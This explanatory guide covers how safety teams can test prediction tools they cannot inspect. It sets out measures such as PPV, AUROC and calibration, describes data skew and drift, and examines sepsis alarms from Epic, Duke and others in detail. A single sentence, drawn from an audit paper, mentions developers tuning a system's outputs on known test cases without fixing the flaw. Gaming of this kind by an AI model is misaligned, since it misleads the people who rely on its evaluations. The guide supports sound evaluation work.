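# How safety teams can check and use AI predictions they cannot audit from the inside

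## What a safety team can and cannot check in a prediction tool

In safety work, a prediction tool is software that turns data into a score, an alert or a forecast about a harm that may be present or coming. Hospitals use these tools to spot patients who are about to deteriorate, employers use them to identify dangerous shifts, and weather services use them to forecast a storm's path. A safety team is the group of people in an organisation whose job is to prevent harm and who make decisions or give advice based on these predictions. A ward nurse or a hurricane forecaster can belong to a safety team. Few of these people built the tool they use, and most cannot look inside it.

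Predictions reach safety teams in several forms. A score puts a number on a single case, such as a phone call reporting that a child is neglected. A ranked list orders many cases, for instance to show a city which water pipes to dig up first. An alert appears when a score passes the threshold, the level above which the tool raises an alarm or the team acts. A forecast describes a future state, usually with a margin of error. The newest form is the written summary, which a language model produces by searching or condensing documents. It usually has no number, so the team must define what an error is before it can count errors.

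Most US workplace safety departments now seem to use AI somewhere. In *The Safety Shift* (2026), a survey of 1,053 managers in the field by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, 20% reported extensive use, 62% moderate or limited use, and 2% none. Wolters Kluwer sells software to these departments and ran the survey online, so the results may overstate AI use. Of the managers surveyed, 38% said they were worried about a lack of transparency in how AI reaches its decisions.

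### Why the inside stays out of reach

The code is often a trade secret, as with the sepsis alarm from the records company Epic Systems, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Developers also tend to keep their training data secret, especially for the large general-purpose models that write summaries. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data were among the most opaque topics. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index's indicators and the addition of new companies, but most companies scored in both years also dropped. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a buyer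 cannot tell whether a good test result comes from memorised answers. Openness varied widely, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scoring 14.

Even with full disclosure, nobody can read a large neural network's rules as they would a checklist, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Many safety departments also have no statistician who could try to interpret them. The managers in the Wolters Kluwer survey ranked a lack of in-house technical expertise among the main obstacles to digitising their work.

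### What outputs and outcomes can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes kinds of access by what an auditor can see. Black-box access lets the auditor enter inputs and see the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the system's internal workings, including the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers development materials, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test findings.

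Without inside access, a safety team cannot determine which features (the input variables) drove a score, whether the training data left out night workers, or exactly which label the developer used. The label is the recorded outcome that the tool learned to predict, and it may differ from the harm the team cares about. Casper and colleagues add that black-box tests can mislead. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, ordinary test sets miss rare failures, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw.

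*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system in use, whatever its internal design, and because they can query an AI system repeatedly in a way that they could not query a human hiring manager. The paper also points out that white-box access typically leaves out the training data.

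The dispute is narrower for a safety team than the two titles suggest. Casper and colleagues are concerned with auditing a system for hidden dangers, including ones that an attacker might bring out. A safety team mainly needs to know how often the tool errs on its own cases, and it has a record of what happened after each prediction, which an outside auditor who can only query the tool lacks. The team can match stored predictions to these outcomes to calculate error rates and compare predicted risks with actual frequencies, both overall and for each group of workers or patients. This requires a contract that lets the team keep the scores, but no access to the tool's code. A developer also cannot tune the tool to cases that have not happened yet. These checks do not show why an error occurred, or reveal failures that have not yet appeared in the team's own cases.

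### The measures, worked through once

Suppose an employer uses a tool to score 10,000 work shifts, and 1% of them end in an injury. That 1% is the base rate, the share of all scored cases in which the harm occurs. The tool has a sensitivity of 80% (the share of real harms it flags) and a specificity of 90% (the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged). The last column of the table shows the same tool at a site where 10% of shifts end in an injury.

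| Measure | How to work it out | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | base rate × 10,000 shifts | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alerts | flagged shifts with an injury | 80 | 800 |
| Missed injuries | unflagged shifts with an injury | 20 | 200 |
| False alerts | flagged shifts without an injury | 990 | 900 |
| Harmless shifts left alone | unflagged shifts without an injury | 8,910 | 8,100 |
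| Sensitivity | true alerts ÷ all injuries | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | harmless shifts left alone ÷ all harmless shifts | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | true alerts ÷ all alerts | 80 ÷ 1,070 = 7.5% | 800 ÷ 1,700 = 47% |
| AUROC | chance that an injury shift scores above a harmless one, counting ties as half | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | injuries predicted against injuries that happened | 100 against 100 | 146 against 1,000 |

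PPV is the share of alerts that turn out to be right. The same tool has a PPV of about 7.5% at a site where the base rate of injury is 1%, and 47% at a site where it is 10%. At either site, an alert multiplies the odds of an injury by eight, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alert rate (0.80 ÷ 0.10). Odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99, and odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9. A buyer can learn very little from a vendor's PPV without the base rate behind it.

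Even 1% is far higher than the ordinary risk of injury or illness in one shift. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 2.3 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in US private industry in 2024. Gelman (2026), in *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters*, reports the same rate for 2025 and asks whether the records behind it can be trusted. At 250 eight-hour shifts a year, that is about one case per 11,000 shifts, and only about one in 1,400 alerts from the tool in the table would be correct. A team can raise the base rate by scoring larger units, such as a month at one site, but the warnings become less specific.

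The percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of a tool when harm is rare. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* makes this point about screening for uncommon conditions. At the 1% site, the tool classifies 89.9% of shifts correctly, but software that never raised an alert would classify 99% correctly.

AUROC avoids that problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it depends only on how the tool ranks cases, it stays at 0.85 at both sites, but it also can't show whether the tool's probabilities are accurate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a tool that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities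 by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the tool would then advise against advanced surgery even for the women at highest risk. They conclude that no AUROC value shows that a tool is useful. AUROC also depends on what counts as a case. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured an AUROC of 0.86 for a hospital alarm when they used each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they counted every prediction.

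A tool is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10 of every 100 cases given a 10% risk come to harm. Suppose the tool in the table gives only two scores, 7.5% with an alert and 0.2% without one. Those scores match the injury rates at the 1% site, but at the dangerous site they predict about 146 injuries and 1,000 happen. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) show the practical effect of such errors with two British tools for predicting heart disease, which had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776. If treatment started at a stated risk of 20%, the well-calibrated tool would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, and the other, which overestimated risk, would have selected 206.

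The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For the ovarian tumour tool, experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for every one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries consider thresholds from 5% to 40% acceptable. The same reasoning applies to shifts. If a team will accept nine false warnings for each right one, the tool at the 1% site scores 80 − 990 ÷ 9 = −30, and the team would do better without it. At the dangerous site, the tool scores 800 − 900 ÷ 9 = +700. A team that only has to send a supervisor for a quick look might accept 50 false alerts for each right one, which would make the tool worth using at both sites. Statisticians call this score, divided by the number of cases, the net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues want developers to report it or a similar measure alongside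 the AUROC and a calibration plot.

### How data skew hides

All these sums assume that the records are sound. Data skew is a systematic difference between the data a tool learned from and the cases it now scores, or between recorded and real harms. It takes several forms, most of which Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) discuss in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*:

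- The tool learned from people, places or years unlike the ones it now scores.
- Some harms never enter the records, as when workers do not report injuries, and the tool learns to treat those cases as safe.
- The label only stands in for the harm, as when a court's tool predicts re-arrest and the judge reads the score as the risk of a new crime.
- The team acts on a warning and changes the outcome, so the record no longer shows what would have happened without it.

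A mismatched population is the easiest problem to catch, because error rates on the team's own cases will be higher than the vendor's. The mismatch can also grow after a tool starts well, as cases, records or practices change. The resulting change in the tool's performance over time is called drift.

Unrecorded harm is harder to find because the team's test relies on the same incomplete log. Suppose 50 more injuries occurred at the 1% site, all unreported and all on shifts the tool didn't flag. Sensitivity calculated from the log would still be 80%, but the true figure would be 53%. Sometimes outcomes are missing because of the decision itself. Courts observe re-arrests only among defendants they release, and lenders observe defaults only on loans they grant. Coston and colleagues cite an analysis of police stops in New York in which there were no disparities in error rates among the people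 stopped, but significant ones when the analysts extended the estimate to all residents. A team that compares groups only among the cases it acted on can miss such a disparity.

A tool trained to predict a stand-in for harm can pass every test that uses the same stand-in, even if the stand-in measures the harm poorly. Some health tools, for example, use medical costs to measure ill health, but Black patients have received worse care, so their costs understate how sick they are. Without seeing any code, a safety team can compare a tool's scores with a different record of the same harm. For example, it can use first-aid logs or insurance claims in addition to the official injury log. Agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the second record may have the same faults as the first.

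A safety team can make a tool look worse by acting on its alerts. If supervisors at the 1% site respond to every alert and prevent 60 of the 80 injuries that were coming on flagged shifts, the log will show 40 injuries, 20 of them on flagged shifts. Measured from that log, sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, PPV from 7.5% to 1.9% and AUROC from 0.85 to 0.70, because the prevented injuries no longer count as correct predictions. A manager who watched only these figures might cancel the tool even though it worked.

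A harmful tool can also look better after deployment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy only to patients whom a tool expects to live longest. The tool predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withholds treatment from patients it would have helped, they die sooner, and the predictions look better than before. The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting with a yes-or-no treatment and two groups of patients, a tool that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing, and so was no use for decisions. A fall in AUROC after launch may be a good or bad sign, and the team can tell which only if it knows what it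 did in response to the warnings.

### Testing before anyone acts

The cleanest time to measure a tool is therefore before anyone acts on its outputs. Local validation means testing a tool on the organisation's own cases and outcomes before relying on it. One way to do this is a silent run, in which the organisation records and scores the tool's outputs but does not show them to the people making decisions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* began with a silent run in which the software read the X-rays but radiologists and clinicians saw none of its results, which reviewers went through afterwards.

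The value of a silent run depends on the outcomes that the team collects. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures like AUROC and PPV, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was actually true in the clinic. Health care has no formal guidelines for these evaluations. The review's co-author Melissa McCradden, quoted in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), warned that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another.

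The test also takes longer when harms are rare. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues cited a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. Reaching that minimum takes 20,000 shifts at the 1% site. At the average US injury rate, it takes about 8,700 worker-years, or about 17 years for a firm of 500 people. Such a firm can still compare the total number of injuries predicted with the number that occurred, which is a much coarser check. It can also pool its records with those of similar firms, though the pooled workforce may not resemble its own.

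### From an accurate score to the right decision

A silent run can show whether the tool is accurate where it will be used. It cannot show whether users can tell when an output is wrong, because they see no outputs during the run. Once they do see outputs, the danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own evidence points the other way. Researchers measure it by giving clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 51% of safety managers named overreliance on AI as a concern. The National Safety Council's *NSC, Wolters Kluwer Enablon Report Finds Adoption of AI Growing Rapidly* (2026) gives the figure as 65%, but in the full report that is the highest figure among organisations less ready for AI.

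Users can also override the tool too often, where an override is any decision that departs from its recommendation. At the 1% site, a supervisor who overrode every alert would be right more than 92% of the time but would prevent none of the 80 injuries. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether users are judging alerts well. The team has to record what happened after both the alerts people followed and those they dismissed.

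A user who spots an error needs a way to report it, and whether the organisation acts correctly on that report depends on its procedures for who can change the threshold, who is told about false alarms and who can switch the tool off. The Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026) recommends setting up an oversight committee, involving safety professionals in testing, and searching incident reports for accidents to which an AI system may have contributed. These proposals are sensible, but they are based on existing literature and not yet on trials of the framework itself. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls in health care for clear ownership, feedback channels and rules for retiring a tool, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire one in routine practice.

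## Sepsis alarms in US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often cannot detect sepsis until it is well advanced, so it is an obvious target for a prediction tool. Hospitals also want such a tool because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis care.

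The most widely used alarm comes from Epic Systems, which also supplies the electronic records of a large share of US hospitals. Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes by weighting each item in a patient's record and adding up the results. Epic recommended an alarm threshold between 5 and 8. It had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health organisations. The alarm came with the records software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) cites a Wired report that researchers at the University of Michigan were the first to validate the alarm independently.

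### The first outside test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which the Michigan team published in 2021, compared the alarm's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the team's own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the alarm flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Of the flagged stays, 843 involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

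The alarm also added little to what clinicians had already noticed. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one in every 38 hospital stays it flagged.

Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also pointed out that the alarm would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed. Identifying them is a real benefit if someone has time to answer the other alerts. However, the choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUROC, because AUROC covers every possible threshold. With a higher threshold, the alarm would also have missed at least as many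 cases.

### How the alarm learned from doctors' suspicions

Much of the disagreement came from how sepsis cases were labelled. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Hospitals and departments bill differently, and clinicians miss some cases. The tool therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients or hospitals.

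The formula also used antibiotics as an input. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis at noon and order antibiotics, and the score might jump at 12:15. If the patient then met the formal criteria for sepsis at one o'clock, a test that included every score before that time would count the jump as a 45-minute warning, even though the doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Researchers call this label leakage.

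In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied a sepsis alarm in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis stays, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor circulation) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers calculated the alarm's accuracy using all its scores, then removed the later scores in two steps.

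| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores from before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before clinicians ordered any of those tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians showed any sign of suspicion, the alarm ranked patients no better than guessing. Leakage is probably only part of the reason, because there is also less information about a patient early in a stay. A simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders also got worse at the last step, from 0.60 to 0.51, though Epic's alarm fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. A hospital can repeat this test without seeing the formula, because its own records hold the time of every score and order.

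### A surge of alerts during COVID-19

An alarm's behaviour can also change while its formula stays the same. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' impression against alert data from Michigan and three other health systems. From the three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to the three weeks after it, the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

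Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts to only about 14%, even if all of the original 953 daily alerts had remained. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from new patients or higher scores.

The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the surge is a warning sign of drift but does not prove it. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, although hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, and those responses may not have suited COVID-19. A safety team can count alerts every day, but it cannot re-estimate PPV until enough patients have either developed sepsis or gone home. At Michigan, the nurses' reports also reached people who could switch the alerts off.

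### A second version, trained on each hospital's patients

Other hospitals' results with the first version were mixed but averaged close to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the sepsis alarm's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of those studies had tested its first-generation tools and that its current sepsis alarm can adapt to each site.

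Version 2 of the alarm came out in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. It also uses a different label, the clinical definition Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. In practice, researchers identify a suspected infection from orders for a culture and antibiotics. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

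Wong and colleagues tested version 2 in 2026 on 227,091 stays, including emergency visits, at four health systems that had each retrained it locally. To compare the sites fairly, they found each site's threshold for catching 60% of the sepsis cases in the test. In the last row of the table, cases left out of the test count as missed.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
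|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

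One hospital cannot copy another's alarm threshold. Michigan would catch 60% of sepsis cases with a threshold of 14, and Emory would catch the same share with a threshold of 37. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. The score is not a probability, and each site had trained its own copy of the tool on different patients.

PPV did not follow AUROC either. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, mainly because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that the tool ranks patients better where more of the sepsis begins before admission, and less well in specialist centres with complicated patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar weakness in version 1, which performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more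 patients with several conditions and more cancer patients.

The missing cases are patients who met the criteria for sepsis during their first hour of care and had no results from a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Epic disclosed that version 2's scores are unreliable in that hour without those results, and the researchers followed its advice to discard such scores, which left these patients with no usable score. The share of missing cases ranged from 9.8% at Emory to 30.1% at Michigan, depending partly on how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood. Clinicians may well have recognised many of these patients on arrival, but the alarm could not have helped with them. Because the sensitivity figure excludes these patients, a sensitivity of 60% means that the alarm caught less than 60% of all sepsis patients.

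Version 2 still beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. The four health systems had kept calculating version 1's scores in the background, and on the same patients its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. The new label and design seem to have removed most of the leakage.

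One reason for caution is that version 2 was already sending alerts during the test. A nurse or doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. A false alert can then count as correct in the records. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alarm for patient care. The definition also leaves out patients with sepsis whom clinicians never treated, who most need an alarm.

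### Counting patients or counting predictions

Tuttle and colleagues used scores from a silent run of version 2 at Tufts Medicine, which has three hospitals in the Boston area. The run lasted from mid-August to the end of October 2024. Tufts used the general version, without local training, and the researchers set the threshold at 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Sepsis developed in 1,049 of the 31,951 stays. The alarm flagged 650 of these before sepsis began, and its specificity was 87.6%. Readers can use these figures to calculate the numbers of missed cases and false alarms.

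| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| Not flagged in time | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Of the 4,482 patients flagged, 650 were flagged correctly. That is a positive predictive value (PPV) of 14.5%, or about six wrongly flagged patients for every correctly flagged one. The AUROC was 0.86. By these measures, the general version at Tufts performed about as well as the retrained versions at the other four health systems.

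All these figures count each stay once, using the patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient did not have sepsis. The researchers also analyzed the same data hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse would experience. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. With this method, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

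The difference comes partly from how each method counts early alerts. Suppose a patient scores above 25 at every hourly check from arrival and develops sepsis after 90 hours. Counted per prediction, the last eight checks are correct and the 80 before them are false alerts. The per-stay method counts the whole stay as one success and ignores those 80. Per-stay results also look better because most patients without sepsis have short visits, which leave few chances for a false alert. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

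Both counts are useful. The per-stay PPV is close to what a hospital needs if it wants to put high-risk patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay. If a nurse must stop and assess the patient after each alert, the hospital needs to know how often sepsis follows soon afterwards. Tuttle and colleagues consider the per-stay AUROC misleading because it covers different lengths of time for patients with and without sepsis. They also see a weakness in per-prediction results, which depend on how far ahead the analyst chooses to look.

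Other tests of version 2 found a much smaller gap. When Wong and colleagues looked 12 hours ahead, the AUROC at the four health systems was only 0.04 to 0.07 lower per prediction than per stay. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction for a locally trained copy run silently at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the north-eastern US. Local training probably explains some of the difference from Tufts, but the method of averaging may explain more. Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. This kept the AUROC from rising just because high scores and sepsis are both most common soon after arrival. The other two teams appear to have pooled predictions from all hours, so that pattern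 would have raised their AUROCs.

Despite the higher AUROCs, there were still many false alerts. At the four health systems, the PPV per prediction was 3% to 5% with the 12-hour window, about the same as at Tufts. Staff at the four systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

### When silencing repeat alerts backfires

The usual remedy for too many alerts is to mute further alerts about a patient for a set time after each one, often eight hours. When Tuttle and colleagues applied an eight-hour mute to the Tufts scores, the per-prediction AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

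The likely cause is the timing of alerts. Scores at Tufts were highest in the first two hours after admission, when 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. If a patient sets off an alert at hour 3 and develops sepsis at hour 12, the alert counts as false under the eight-hour rule because it came nine hours early. The mute then blocks any new alert until hour 11, which covers most of the hours in which one would have been correct. Patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off early false alerts, so the mute blocks useful warnings about them.

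Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend muting because it greatly reduced the number of alerts in their data, though the PPV stayed low. Muting saves work by removing repeated false alerts, but it can also remove correct ones, and the balance depends on when alerts and sepsis occur at a given hospital. A nurse who saw the alert at hour 3 might still be watching the patient at hour 12, which the AUROC does not measure. A safety team can try several mute lengths on stored scores before choosing one.

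### The same scores under three definitions

Every figure so far depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores from 198,494 stays with three common definitions. Sepsis-3 is the definition used to train the tool. SEP-1 comes from Medicare's rules for judging hospitals' sepsis care. The Adult Sepsis Event, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's definition for tracking sepsis across the population, requires stronger evidence of infection, including sustained antibiotic treatment. The PPVs in the table are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alerts.

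| Definition | Stays with sepsis | AUROC per stay | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A vendor or critic could truthfully report an AUROC of either 0.94 or 0.85, depending on which definition of sepsis they used. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but its PPV is well below that of Sepsis-3 because fewer than half as many stays meet its definition. The results under Sepsis-3 agreed with Epic's figures for version 2, which were an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 and a PPV of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV at that sensitivity was 20%. Epic's figures for its first version had held up much less well at Michigan.

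The mix of patients mattered as much as the definition of sepsis. In 68% of the stays, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 374 of those 135,163 visits met Sepsis-3. These patients raise the overall AUROC because they are easy to rank below someone who is seriously ill. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. For individual predictions looking eight hours ahead, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The alarm distinguishes sepsis least well among the sickest patients because nearly all of them have abnormal test results.

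Across all stays, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance for Sepsis-3, catching 82% of cases while flagging 21% of stays. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best threshold was 18, which still flagged 36% of them. No threshold produced a PPV above 50%.

Dutta and colleagues also looked for leakage. Limiting the test to scores from before clinicians ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not change the AUROC under Sepsis-3. Limiting it to scores from before the first lactate test lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. A lactate order is often an early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, so some of the alarm's apparent early warnings may still come after a doctor already suspects it. They also recalculated accuracy every week and found no drift during the run, which lasted less than six months.

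### An alarm that held up elsewhere, and one that sped up treatment

Local retraining is not always necessary. Duke University built Sepsis Watch from 2014 and 2015 patient records and has used it in routine care since November 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it, without retraining it on Ohio patients, on 205,005 visits to four Ohio emergency departments, two of which had no hospital attached. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives PPVs of 16% to 24% at 60% sensitivity, about the same as those of Epic's version 2.

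The tool performed well in the test, which used an eight-hour mute. That does not contradict the Tufts result, because the Ohio researchers counted only the first 36 hours of each visit and accepted alerts up to 12 hours before sepsis. They also used old records, and several of the researchers came from Duke, where colleagues had developed the tool. Still, the tool kept its accuracy several years later and several hundred miles away, whereas version 1 of Epic's alarm lost accuracy at Michigan.

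Whether an alarm helps patients can depend on how staff respond to it as well as on its accuracy. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) evaluated a children's alarm at two emergency departments. When a child's score passed the threshold, a nurse saw an alert and clinicians could call a "sepsis huddle", a short meeting to decide what to do. The tool was less accurate than its vendor had reported, but the health system had adapted it to its own workflow. The average time to a first dose of fluids fell by 16.7 minutes. The time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

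Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% of children with sepsis (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could be due to chance. The study compared the periods before and after the alarm started, so other improvements in care may have contributed. Recorded sepsis also rose from 0.28% to 0.34% of visits. If staff began to notice milder cases, the death rate would fall even without better treatment.

The same problem affects much of the evidence that sepsis alarms save lives. Dutta and colleagues describe one hospital study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after the launch of an alert based on Epic's alarm, but that study relied on billing codes and may have picked up milder cases after the launch. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. This association is encouraging, but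 it covers many different systems and cannot show whether a particular alarm works. For version 2 of Epic's tool, neither the four-system test nor the Mass General Brigham run measured any effect on survival.

### How to test a sepsis alarm locally

Health systems commonly install sepsis alarms without checking them on their own patients. These studies suggest a practical order for doing so.

1. Choose a definition of sepsis, and of the moment it begins, before looking at any scores. Mass General Brigham's team checked its automatic definitions against 35 randomly chosen patient records. A hospital should also review some patients who never received antibiotics, since definitions that rely on treatment orders will miss untreated sepsis.
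2. Do a silent run of the exact version that will go live, including any local training. At the rate Tufts recorded sepsis, a system of its size would collect 200 cases in about two weeks, though it would need longer to see how winter infections affect the alarm. A hospital that depends on an older alarm can leave it on and run the new one silently beside it, remembering that the old alerts will still influence treatment.
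3. Include every patient with sepsis in the main sensitivity figure, and count those without a usable score as missed. Report separately how many there were and why the tool could not score them.
4. Repeat the calculation with only the scores from before the first culture, lactate test or antibiotic order. A large fall means that the alarm mostly repeats what clinicians already suspect.
5. Calculate AUROC and PPV both per stay and per prediction, and do so separately for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care.
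6. Ask the staff who will answer the alerts how many they can handle in a day, then find the thresholds and mute lengths that stay within that number and compare how many cases each would miss. In Ohio, raising the Sepsis Watch threshold at the largest site from 0.1 to 0.6 cut alerts from 147 a day to 29, and the tool still caught 84% of cases. Valan and colleagues advise letting front-line clinicians review flagged patients during the silent run before anyone fixes the threshold.
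7. After launch, track the number of alerts per patient every day and recheck accuracy regularly, and decide in advance who can pause the alarm. Record how quickly patients with sepsis receive antibiotics and fluids, and compare this with the period before launch.

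## Predicting workplace injuries

An employer that wants to predict injuries has far fewer outcomes to learn from than a hospital testing a sepsis alarm, which can collect hundreds of cases within weeks. Many of its workers' injuries also never enter the records.

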